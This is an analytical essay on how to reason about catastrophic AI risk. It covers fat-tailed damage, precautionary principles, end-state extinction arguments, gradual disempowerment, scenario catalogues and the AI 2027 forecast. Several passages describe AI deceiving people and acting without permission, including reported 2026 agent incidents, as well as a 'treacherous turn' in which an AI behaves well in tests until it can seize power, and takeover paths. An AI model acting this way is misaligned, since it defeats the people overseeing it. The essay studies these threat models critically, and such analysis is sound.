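At 10°C, the two curves differ by a factor of 20,000. On the fat-tailed curve, each doubling of the warming cuts the probability roughly eightfold. The extremes add little to the expected loss if damage rises by less than that with each doubling, but if damage rises faster, each doubling adds more than the last and the total grows without limit. More generally, if the chance of exceeding x falls as x^−a and damage grows as x^k, the expected loss is infinite whenever k is at least a, which is about 3 here.

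Weitzman acknowledges that a fat tail alone would not change policy much. In the standard economic model he criticised, 10°C of warming destroys only 19 percent of world output. That is the same as growing by 1.9 percent a year instead of 2 for two centuries. With such mild damage, he says, extreme warming hardly matters whatever else people assume.

Weitzman explained in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) how fat tails can come from ignorance about how a system works. Someone who estimates the spread of a bell curve from a few observations has to allow for a much larger true spread, which makes extreme outcomes more probable. More data would help, but there is little of it for events far outside past experience. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines such a tail with strong risk aversion, meaning that as people get poorer, the harm from each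 further loss grows without limit. The expected loss then becomes infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

William Nordhaus, who built the best-known of the standard climate models, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but found that the theorem's conditions do not hold in many uncertain situations. The assumption about risk aversion is particularly demanding. Taken literally, it means that people should give up almost everything they own to remove any chance, however small, of losing it all, which hardly anyone does. In 2011 Weitzman wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular mathematics. That weaker position is reasonable, because an unlikely catastrophe can dominate a decision even if the expected loss from it is finite.

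The infinite expected loss doesn't carry over directly to AI, because extinction caps the loss, at least for someone who counts only people alive today. The expected loss then depends mostly on the probability of extinction and on how much counting future generations would raise that cap.

Weitzman's comparison of the two curves is more useful because they have the same median but would justify very different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that they aim to describe the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. They could therefore be right that AI will most likely resemble electricity, while the chance of catastrophe is still large enough to determine what governments should do. The incidents of 2026 are limited as evidence in the same way, since two analysts could agree completely about how often agents will break into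 companies and still give estimates thousands of times apart for the chance of irreparable harm.

This doesn't establish that AI has a fat tail. Weitzman had 22 published estimates of climate sensitivity and 800,000 years of ice-core data, and he still called his own curve-fitting little more than conjecture. Nobody has comparable data for AI. The same ignorance applies to the harm that a government or company with a monopoly on AI could do, so a fat tail does not by itself favour restricting AI.

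### Can precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein's best-known objection to precaution is that every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he considers a strong principle that requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to cause significant harm. Since every option carries risk, this principle forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between. Requiring licences for AI might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a treatment, protect a monopoly or drive research to a less careful country.

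Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds this principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall objects that Sunstein tacitly assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Most versions apply only to severe threats. Daniel Steel and others point to historical cases in which regulating would have been much less dangerous than not regulating. Randall accepts that a precaution should not increase overall danger.

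The defenders' answer works well for asbestos, because no regulator risked a catastrophe by banning it. It is weaker for AI licensing, which could lead to a monopoly on very powerful AI. Such a monopoly could itself be catastrophic, so limiting the principle to severe threats still leaves severe threats on both sides. The answer works better for narrower measures, such as independent testing or prompt reporting of incidents, which would be hard to use to seize power.

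Martin Peterson raises a more technical objection, claiming to prove that no serious precautionary principle is consistent with some reasonable conditions of rational choice. Randall replies that Peterson assumes people can list and rank every outcome and compare how likely they are, which they cannot do in the cases that call for precaution. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* weakens that reply by extending Peterson's results to cases in which people lack probabilities or cannot compare values.

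Sunstein offers two narrower precautionary principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). One of them, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, calls for special precautions against the worst cases when outcomes could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons for it in a companion article of the same year. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions with immediate costs and distant benefits. And under real uncertainty, people lack the probabilities that an ordinary calculation requires. Only the last reason is an argument for maximin. The other two are reasons to correct for common mistakes while still counting costs and benefits.

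Cass Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when a harm would be permanent and regulators know little about its size or likelihood. Under it, regulators should buy an "option", accepting some expense now to be able to prevent the harm later. For AI, a government might require developers to register large training runs and give itself the legal power to halt them, without using that power yet.

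The earlier table can show what such an option is worth. Suppose it makes the outcome worse by 1 in every future, and half the time a warning comes early enough for the government to turn a loss of −100 into −20. If control would otherwise be lost, these warnings improve the outcome by an average of 40 compared with waiting, so the option is worth taking when the chance of losing control is above 2.5 percent. If warnings come in time only once in ten cases, the average gain is 8 and the chance has to exceed 12.5 percent. People who expect bad behaviour to become visible early, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, should find this option attractive, while those who expect AI to hide its aims until it is too late have more reason to restrict AI at once.

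### One model or a hundred

Even a narrower principle leaves open whether to judge decisions one at a time or together. In a commentary on ways that humanity might survive advanced AI, Vredenburgh considers a principle that forbids policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. A single decision to release a slightly better model adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so the principle would allow the release and might even require it. If a government applied the same principle to all such decisions together, it would probably have to be cautious.

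Suppose each new model adds a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, independent of the others, and the principle applies above 1 percent. No single release would reach the threshold, but a hundred releases would carry a combined chance of about 9.5 percent. In the three-future table, an official would wait if they considered one release, but would build resilience and be close to restricting if they considered all hundred together.

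Vredenburgh thinks the precautionary principle doesn't specify which scope officials should use. She expects politicians to take the short view, as they have with climate change. A law that requires a separate judgement on each model would make this more likely, because a regulator could approve every model on good grounds and never consider their combined risk. Anthropic's proposed bill has this weakness, since a judge could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk. A legislature could reduce the problem by limiting the combined risk, but regulators would then need the probability estimates that worst-case rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

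## What do arguments from an end state establish?

Some people think they can judge the danger without estimating the risk of each new model, because they expect almost every path to very capable AI to end the same way. They are right that an outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the events leading to it. We can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without knowing which moves the champion will play. Under the Elo system that chess federations use to rate players, a player rated 800 points above an opponent can expect to score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−800/400)), or about 99 percent.

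People can confidently predict who will win at chess because they know the rules and have records of millions of games. Wack's planners at Shell could likewise point to reserves and revenues when they concluded that the oil price would rise on every path. Nobody has a record of contests between people and a superintelligence, so anyone who predicts the winner has to argue from premises about what such an AI would want and could do.

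Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can see so far ahead. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they imagine people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. People who argue from an end state can answer that they claim to predict only who would end up in control, not the machines, but whether that answer works depends on the premises of their argument.

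### From capable AI to extinction

The best-known versions of the argument are in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The table divides their reasoning into eight premises. Evidence could support or undermine the empirical premises, while the conceptual ones depend mostly on what it means to have a goal or be intelligent.

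| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| AI can become far better than people at the skills that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and engineering | Empirical |
| Somebody will build such an AI before anyone knows how to control its aims | Human choice |
| The AI will pursue goals over long periods and in many situations | Empirical, partly human choice |
| A highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal | Conceptual |
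| Training will not reliably give the AI the goals its developers intend | Empirical |
| For almost any goal, it helps to have more resources and to avoid being switched off | Conceptual |
| If the AI tries to take control, people will fail to stop it | Empirical, partly human choice |
| People will not survive what the AI then does | Empirical |

Bostrom gave the conceptual premises their usual names. The "orthogonality thesis" is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so an AI would not become kind simply by becoming more intelligent. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same things as means to those goals. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips could both benefit from more computers.

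Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on training. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, but they do not write its motives and cannot yet read them reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. It favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food, but their descendants also enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly end up wanting something that only resembled helpfulness during training.

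Bostrom treats catastrophe as a plausible default, while Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They apparently think extinction can still be avoided, since they want governments to stop the work. Even if we assume that somebody builds the AI, the argument for extinction depends on six more premises. A reader who gave each of them a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of extinction at about 53 percent.

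*AI Survival Stories* (2025) reduces the argument to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either is false. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming that powerful, or people could ban the research. Otherwise, a powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. This list is a useful check on the claim that every path ends in humanity's destruction, because a defender of that claim has to rule out all four possibilities.

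### Is intelligence enough to win?

AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* describes AI systems that have goals and are better than people at many valuable tasks, including strategic decisions. In this scenario, their superior performance lets them take control of the future. Much of the disagreement is about whether superior performance would lead to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence has no single scale, and that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters. The AI Futures Project replies by citing a joke paper from 2017. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. Size also has no single scale, since a long, thin snake is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another. But a jumbo jet is still plainly larger than a person, just as Mozart was plainly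 more intelligent than a tree shrew.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is incoherent, but it does not show how much power intelligence brings. A chess champion with only a king and a pawn would lose to a competent beginner with a full set of pieces. People now control the power stations, armies and data centres. According to *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity* in The Free Press Journal, the AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks the story of an AI that turns the planet into paperclips confuses intelligence with power. He expects such an AI to run into planning permissions, lawsuits and public anger long before it finished.

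A defender can answer that people would give AI the access it needs, as officials do in the British government's Take-Off scenario. That is plausible, but the outcome then depends on decisions along the way, such as whether a government connects AI to critical services. The more an end-state argument relies on such decisions, the more readers can dispute it step by step, as they would a scenario.

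Extinction also requires more than a loss of control, so someone could accept the case for losing control and still reject the case for extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) separates the death of all living humans from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose meaningful influence and cannot regain it. Walsh writes that viruses that spread easily tend to be less lethal, and he estimates that the remaining nuclear arsenals could kill roughly half of humanity, mostly through famine. Either weapon might therefore leave survivors, and even a small surviving population would not count as extinction.

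Defenders of these arguments often decline to specify how an AI would kill people. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety, as finding it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismisses the arguments as science fiction. Walsh says the hardest scenario to argue against is one in which people cannot foresee how a superintelligence would kill them, just as a dog cannot understand nuclear war.

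The comparison with the dog shows that people's failure to think of a method is weak evidence of safety, but the comparison is not evidence of danger. If a defender answers every objection to a particular method by saying that the AI would find another, no finding about methods could count against the conclusion. Support for the conclusion has to come from the other premises, such as those about whether training gives models the intended goals, and researchers can study those.

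### Assuming an adversary

If a building has 1,000 windows and one is unlocked, a branch that a storm blows against a random window has a 0.1 percent chance of hitting the unlocked one. A burglar who has time to try every window will certainly get in. The share of locked windows is therefore a good guide to the danger from the storm but a very bad guide to the danger from the burglar. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all* similarly says that people who might use AI to attack need only one method that works, while a defender has to prepare for many.

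A capable, hostile AI would search for exceptions in the same way, and it could also make test results misleading. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 0.03 percent of the time, as long as later use resembles the tests. That condition doesn't hold in Bostrom's "treacherous turn", where an AI that wants power has a reason to behave well while it is too weak to take it. Such an AI would pass all 10,000 tests, but the results wouldn't show how it would behave once it was strong enough.

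The argument from an adversary has limits. The burglar will find the unlocked window but cannot walk through a wall. Planners should therefore assume the worst that an adversary is capable of, which may be much less than the worst they can imagine. Searching can also be risky. If every locked window the burglar tried carried a 10 percent chance of arrest, he would have only about a 1 percent chance of finding the unlocked one before being arrested. A cleverer burglar might work out from the street which window to try, and people who fear superintelligence expect it to be able to find weaknesses in a similar way.

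The argument explains why a hostile AI would be dangerous even if it failed very rarely in tests, but it assumes that the AI is hostile. That assumption has to be supported separately, by the premises about goals and training.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2021 post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people assume the worst for several distinct reasons and often confuse them. They might face an adversary, or they might want to correct for optimism, because projects tend to go worse than planned. A cryptographer might assume the worst because proving that a code resists every attack of a certain kind is easier than guessing which attacks are likely. A researcher might concentrate on the worst case because work on it would matter most if it happened.

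These reasons support different conclusions. A capable adversary makes the worst case likely, whereas someone using maximin would plan for it however unlikely it was. Correcting for optimism justifies moving an estimate somewhat towards the bad outcomes. The cryptographer's and the researcher's reasons have no bearing on likelihood. A safety researcher can sensibly spend a career assuming that AI is deceptive while thinking that it probably won't be, and readers would be wrong to treat that assumption as a prediction.

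### What makes a risk speculative?

When Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative, they mean that its true value may be zero and that further research or observation could settle whether it is. For example, early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course already determined whether it would hit, and more measurements showed that it wouldn't. The risk of nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because the weapons exist and so the risk is not zero. An estimate of 10 percent for the next decade would mostly reflect accidents and decisions that haven't happened yet, so more research now could not settle whether a war will occur.

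Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of a speculative risk does not imply that the risk is small or unimportant, although "speculative" suggests "far-fetched" in everyday language. An asteroid with a 2 percent chance of impact warrants extensive observation. By their definition, research is especially valuable for speculative risks. The AI Futures Project's complaint that people use the category to give such risks low priority is therefore an objection to how people use the category rather than to the definition.

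The asteroid example is also comforting because astronomers could settle the question from a safe distance. Researchers can study deception and unwanted goals in today's models, but the last piece of evidence about a superintelligence might come only from building one, and by then it could be too late to act on it.

AI systems have now provided some of the evidence, most clearly in the Hugging Face attack. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, finds little sign that the agents were acting of their own volition. That matters less than it may seem, because a program can pursue an aim nobody intended without having anything like a human will. The article also says that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage.

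AI has already deceived people and acted without permission, so this risk is no longer speculative. These incidents support the premise that training does not reliably produce the intended goals. They are much weaker evidence that AI will pursue its own goals over long periods, since the agents seem to have been trying to do well on a test. They provide almost no evidence that AI could defeat a determined human response. Business Today reports that current systems are far from the hypothetical capabilities that causing human extinction would require.

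So part of the argument should be classified differently. Catastrophic misalignment as a whole still meets Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, because the risk would be zero if, for example, no AI could ever gain enough power. But if evidence supported the remaining empirical premises, the uncertainty would increasingly be about what governments and companies choose to do. The risk would then be more like that of nuclear war than that of an asteroid strike, and further research could no longer reduce it to zero.

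### Decisive and accumulative paths

An existential catastrophe from AI can begin without a takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways it could happen. On the decisive path, an uncontrollable superintelligence or something similar openly seizes control. On the accumulative path, many smaller disruptions interact and gradually weaken economic and political structures, until society crosses a threshold and cannot recover.

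*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several dangers as accumulative, including the erosion of shared knowledge, concentrated power, mass unemployment and people's growing dependence on machines. Walsh considers such a path the most probable of the five he discusses, with job losses, misinformation and political polarisation gradually undermining a society's ability to sustain itself.

Accumulation leads to collapse only if damage builds up faster than people repair it. In an invented example, AI adds 10 units of damage a year and society repairs half of the existing damage each year, so the total levels off at 20. If the disruptions also weaken courts, newspapers and public finances, so that society repairs only a tenth each year, the total climbs towards 100. A society that would collapse at 60 survives in the first case but not in the second, although the yearly damage is the same. Narayanan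 and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience therefore makes sense even for someone who takes existential risk seriously. A licence for training frontier models might do little to prevent this kind of collapse, because much of the damage could come from widely used systems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes an end state that people could reach through ordinary trends. Governments have to pay some attention to citizens partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Companies need workers and customers. If AI does more of this work, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want. A company that refuses to replace its managers may lose to one that does, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Each decision can be sensible for whoever makes it, and no AI has to deceive anyone.

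The gradual accounts combine the two styles of reasoning. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, their supporters argue that events tend towards a particular end, but the path they describe consists of adoption, competition and lost jobs, which a scenario writer can track. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises these accounts but credits them with more realism because they consider how technology becomes part of society.

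People might well notice that they were losing influence, but that may not be enough to make them stop, because a company or country that stopped alone could suffer serious losses. Showing that the loss of influence would be permanent is harder, because under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, people would also have to lose the means of restoring it. States that rely on oil revenue are a partial test, since their governments depend less on taxing citizens' work. Some have neglected or repressed their people, while Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has not. This suggests that the economic pressure to neglect people is real but that institutions can withstand it, at least while people still hold the important offices.

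### Ninety-five scenarios

According to RBC-Ukraine, a systematic review published in autumn 2026 screened 3,184 documents and kept 58 works that described at least one complete path to extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent dystopia. It found 95 scenarios in these works and sorted them into eight categories. In four of these, control passes to a single AI, to several independent AIs or to a coordinated group of AIs, or people gradually hand it over. The other four are AI-supported totalitarianism, inequality as workers lose their jobs, inventions with fatal consequences, and automated war. RBC-Ukraine also gives totals for three broader groups, but these add up to only 64, so they don't show how the 95 scenarios divide.

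The paper warns that the number of scenarios in a category does not indicate how likely the category is. Describing a takeover by one AI, by several and by a coordinated group produces three scenarios but does not make a takeover more likely. The chance that at least one scenario happens depends on how the scenarios are related. If each of the 95 had a 1 percent chance and no two could happen together, that chance would be 95 percent. If they were independent, it would be about 62 percent. If they all required the same breakthrough and would all follow from it, it could be as low as 1 percent.

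How reviewers choose documents also matters. Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute's *Solving the Right Problem* describes what appears to be the same project. The organisers looked for works that developed a model of existential risk or a way of classifying such models, and excluded those that only cited other people's. A paper arguing that no path leads to existential catastrophe would have had no scenario to contribute. The 95 scenarios are also not independent evidence, since many of their writers have probably read Bostrom.

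The catalogue does show that people have described complete paths in some detail. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, compiled their own set of stories because so many people respond to warnings of extinction by asking "But how?". They present the stories as possibilities that people can work to avoid. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) found 13 categories of risk in the academic literature and likewise did not judge their plausibility.

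Reviewers who did look at the quality of the arguments were less impressed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", according to Human-IST's *AI going rogue* (2026). An earlier review, summarised in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, found that philosophical discussion was by far the most common method and that few researchers had modelled the risks. These weaknesses are serious, but they don't show that the claims are false. Bareis and his colleagues also looked only at peer-reviewed work, while much of the debate takes place in books and online forums.

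A catalogue is most useful when it breaks a path into steps that somebody can check. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts published scenarios into concrete and not concrete for its own analysis. Nuclear war started by AI is a good example of a checkable path. The Los Angeles Times cites a 2025 RAND report which concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in the command systems. RAND added that this could change if governments made AI part of the decision chain or if an AI gained unauthorised access. Officials can therefore give that path little weight for now and reconsider if either happens.

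## What can a detailed storyline or a crisis exercise show?

Officials can check a path to disaster only if somebody writes down its steps. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, which does this at unusual length. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and gives dates, revenues and amounts of computing power.

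The authors wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing with what they thought would most likely come next until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and repeated the process. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

For 2025 and 2026, "AI 2027" mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, which it expresses as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. In early 2026 the fictional company OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5, so it makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The scenario attributes about half of all AI progress to algorithms and the rest to computing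 power, so overall progress would be about 1.25 times as fast. In 2027 the multiplier reaches 50, and a year's progress on algorithms takes about a week.

AI 2027 warns that this later part is much less predictable. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027. The paper says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. A reader who follows the story month by month could easily forget how wide that range is.

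The story has two endings. In the ending written first, OpenBrain keeps racing against DeepCent, and a misaligned AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and builds AI that it can understand and control, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

AI 2027 is a forecast, because it aims for "predictive accuracy" and invites people to check its claims later. It is also a scenario, since it follows one of many possible futures. Although it states that it is not a recommendation, a story in which humanity dies after a decision that readers can see coming is bound to work as a warning too. This makes arguments about it confusing, because if people avoid what it describes, it fails as a forecast but succeeds as a warning.

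The title *AI 2027* added to the confusion. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Suppose AGI has an 18 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and 10 percent in 2030, with smaller chances in each later year. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 82 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive that year, and the median is 2030. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same point about the plot. Real history contains strange events that delay things, but adding any particular one to a story makes the story less likely. So the most likely single story is unrealistically smooth, and MIRI predicted that people would look back on it as too fast.

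### Grading the first year

MIRI was right, at least about 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that real progress moved at about 65 percent of the speed in the story.

The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions varied a lot. It predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But its valuation reached $500 billion in October, and the scenario had a company reaching that value by June.

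Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged their results by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would have dominated a simple average. They would have scored better by averaging the 15 predictions individually, which gives a pace of 75 percent, with a median of 84 percent. Averaging by category seems the right choice, since they care mainly about what AI can do with the computing power.

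They then used the grade to adjust the forecast. The story's rapid takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The grade for 2025 gives little support to the frightening part of the story. The authors graded their own predictions, and they admit that some of the descriptive ones were easy or already true when they published. More importantly, most of what they predicted for 2025 would also have happened if AI were a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor could have agreed that agents would be impressive but unreliable and that revenue would grow quickly. The two sides disagree about what happens once AI does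 most AI research, and nothing in 2025 tested that.

The predictions for 2026 are a slightly harder test. In the story, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion, while Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If those figures are right, revenue was again higher than in the story and valuation again lower. A version of the accompanying forecasting model that matches the story's speed also has AI completing three-week coding tasks with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 70 minutes at that success rate, so the task length would have had to double about every six and a half weeks to reach three weeks by then.

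The authors' dates have moved both later and earlier. Sarma and colleagues record that Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI went from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reports that his median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In a later update, their dates became slightly earlier again.

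Sarma and colleagues think the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice, because both dates are much earlier than most experts expected five years ago. That may be true when deciding whether to prepare at all. But if a legislature needs two years to pass a law and another to set up an agency, those three years could easily determine whether the law takes effect in time.

### The argument over the timeline model

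In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which criticized the calculations behind the story's early date for superhuman coding. *AI 2027* had extrapolated METR's time horizons, and in one version of the model each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, as in the OECD's accelerating class.

titotal objected that the rule makes the starting point almost irrelevant. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and superhuman coding is 12 doublings away. The model reaches it in about 32 months. Now suppose today's AI is actually 64 times worse, so that it needs six more doublings. Those would add 27 months if the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months. With the accelerating rule, they add only six. The early date comes largely from the assumed shape of the curve, and measurements of present AI do very little to change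 it. titotal thought the authors had given weak reasons for that shape, and also found mistakes in how they had built and presented the model.

Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model. He defended the general approach on the grounds that any forecast this far ahead has to rely on judgement, and that the authors had not based their dates on the model alone. They also expected doublings to get faster because an AI that can complete a one-year project may need few new skills to complete a two-year project, whereas going from one minute to two might require learning a good deal. The project has since built a new model and acknowledges that a graph it shared of the old one contained an error.

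titotal's point about sensitivity is a strong one. If a 64-fold change in the evidence moves the answer by six months, the model mostly restates what its authors believed about acceleration. This weakens the case for 2027 without providing a case for any later date. It also illustrates a complaint by Sarma and colleagues, who found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce influential AI forecasts or look for coding errors in them. In this case a blogger did it within three months and found real mistakes.

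### Ten steps at 80 percent

Even with a perfect timeline model, a long story would be less likely than any of its parts. If each of a story's ten steps has an 80 percent chance of following from the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of coming true (0.8¹⁰). At 90 percent per step, the chance is about 35 percent. AI 2027 makes far more than ten claims, so the chance that all of them come true is practically zero.

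In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland acknowledges a trade-off between detail and likelihood. He says people who stay vague are more likely to be right, but he thinks it is valuable to work out a specific hypothesis even if it is unlikely. He aimed for a story as plausible as that much detail allowed.

Another common defence is that the story represents a family of similar paths. If Chinese spies never steal OpenBrain's model, for example, DeepCent might still keep up by copying published methods, and the race would go on. Suppose the story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of happening as written. The exact story then has a chance of about 11 percent. But if events get back on course after three out of four failures, each step has a 95 percent chance of leaving the overall direction intact, and the chance that all ten do is about 60 percent.

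This defence holds only if events really would get back on course, which the defender has to show. Some failures would rule out the whole family of futures. For instance, if developers learn to give AI the goals they intend, no amount of espionage would restore the original ending. Somebody also has to say beforehand which futures belong to the family. The pace multiplier makes this harder, because almost any slow year can count as the same story at a lower speed.

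The same arithmetic applies to comforting stories. A detailed account in which AI spreads slowly, regulators catch every serious fault and no government ever panics also depends on many things going right. Dismissing AI 2027 because it is a long chain of events doesn't give critics evidence for their own chain.

### What detail does to judgement

Readers tend to make the opposite mistake and find a story more convincing as it becomes more detailed. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983. In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice. About 85 percent thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The first cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

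They found the same effect among professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The typical estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion followed by the suspension. The added detail more than tripled the estimate, when it should have lowered it.

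Some psychologists think the Linda result partly reflects how people understand the word "probable". Rewording a question can also reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked a question about heart attacks using numbers of people out of 100 instead of percentages, the share of people who made the error fell from about two thirds to a quarter. Anyone presenting a scenario could likewise ask readers in how many of 100 possible futures each step happens.

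A related problem is that an outcome can seem more likely when people divide it into the ways it could happen. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students in the early 1990s how likely it was that a random death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58 percent. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73 percent.

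In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' predictions, describes experiments with specialists on Canada and Japan. The specialists judged how likely various broad political futures were, then worked through detailed scenarios of how each could come about. Afterwards they considered many of the futures more likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected, apparently because they found it easy to imagine each story.

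The Tetlock result is a serious concern for anyone who uses scenarios about AI. An official who reads a vivid account of an AI takeover may raise their estimate of its probability, then do the same for mass unemployment after reading about that, without lowering any other estimate. Adding up the estimates would at least reveal the mistake. But people can also start with an estimate that is too low. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) recall in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, that before September 2001 American agencies had warnings about aircraft as weapons and did not act because they found the plot highly unlikely. Working through such a plot in detail might have corrected their estimate. The psychological experiments show that detail raises people's estimates, but they can't show whether an official's first estimate was too low or too high.

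Evidence on whether scenario planning leads to better decisions is thinner. Its supporters expect it to counter tunnel vision and anchoring (staying too close to a first estimate), but Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence for this mixed. Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar, found in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after developing several scenarios, which is an improvement for people who start out overconfident. In an experiment published in 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made management students less sensitive to the wording of a choice and improved their decisions on the measure used. These results are encouraging, but they come from students working on exercises. A company that prepared for an oil shock can't rerun the decade without its scenarios, so most of the favourable evidence from real organisations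 consists of stories like Shell's.

### Writing out how a policy succeeds

The AI Futures Project wants people to use storylines to test policies as well as to imagine futures. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone who proposes a policy to write a plausible, concrete future in which that policy makes the world better. Scenario scrutiny looks for the weak points in one plan rather than exploring many possibilities, as ordinary scenario planning does. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each actor would behave that way given its interests.

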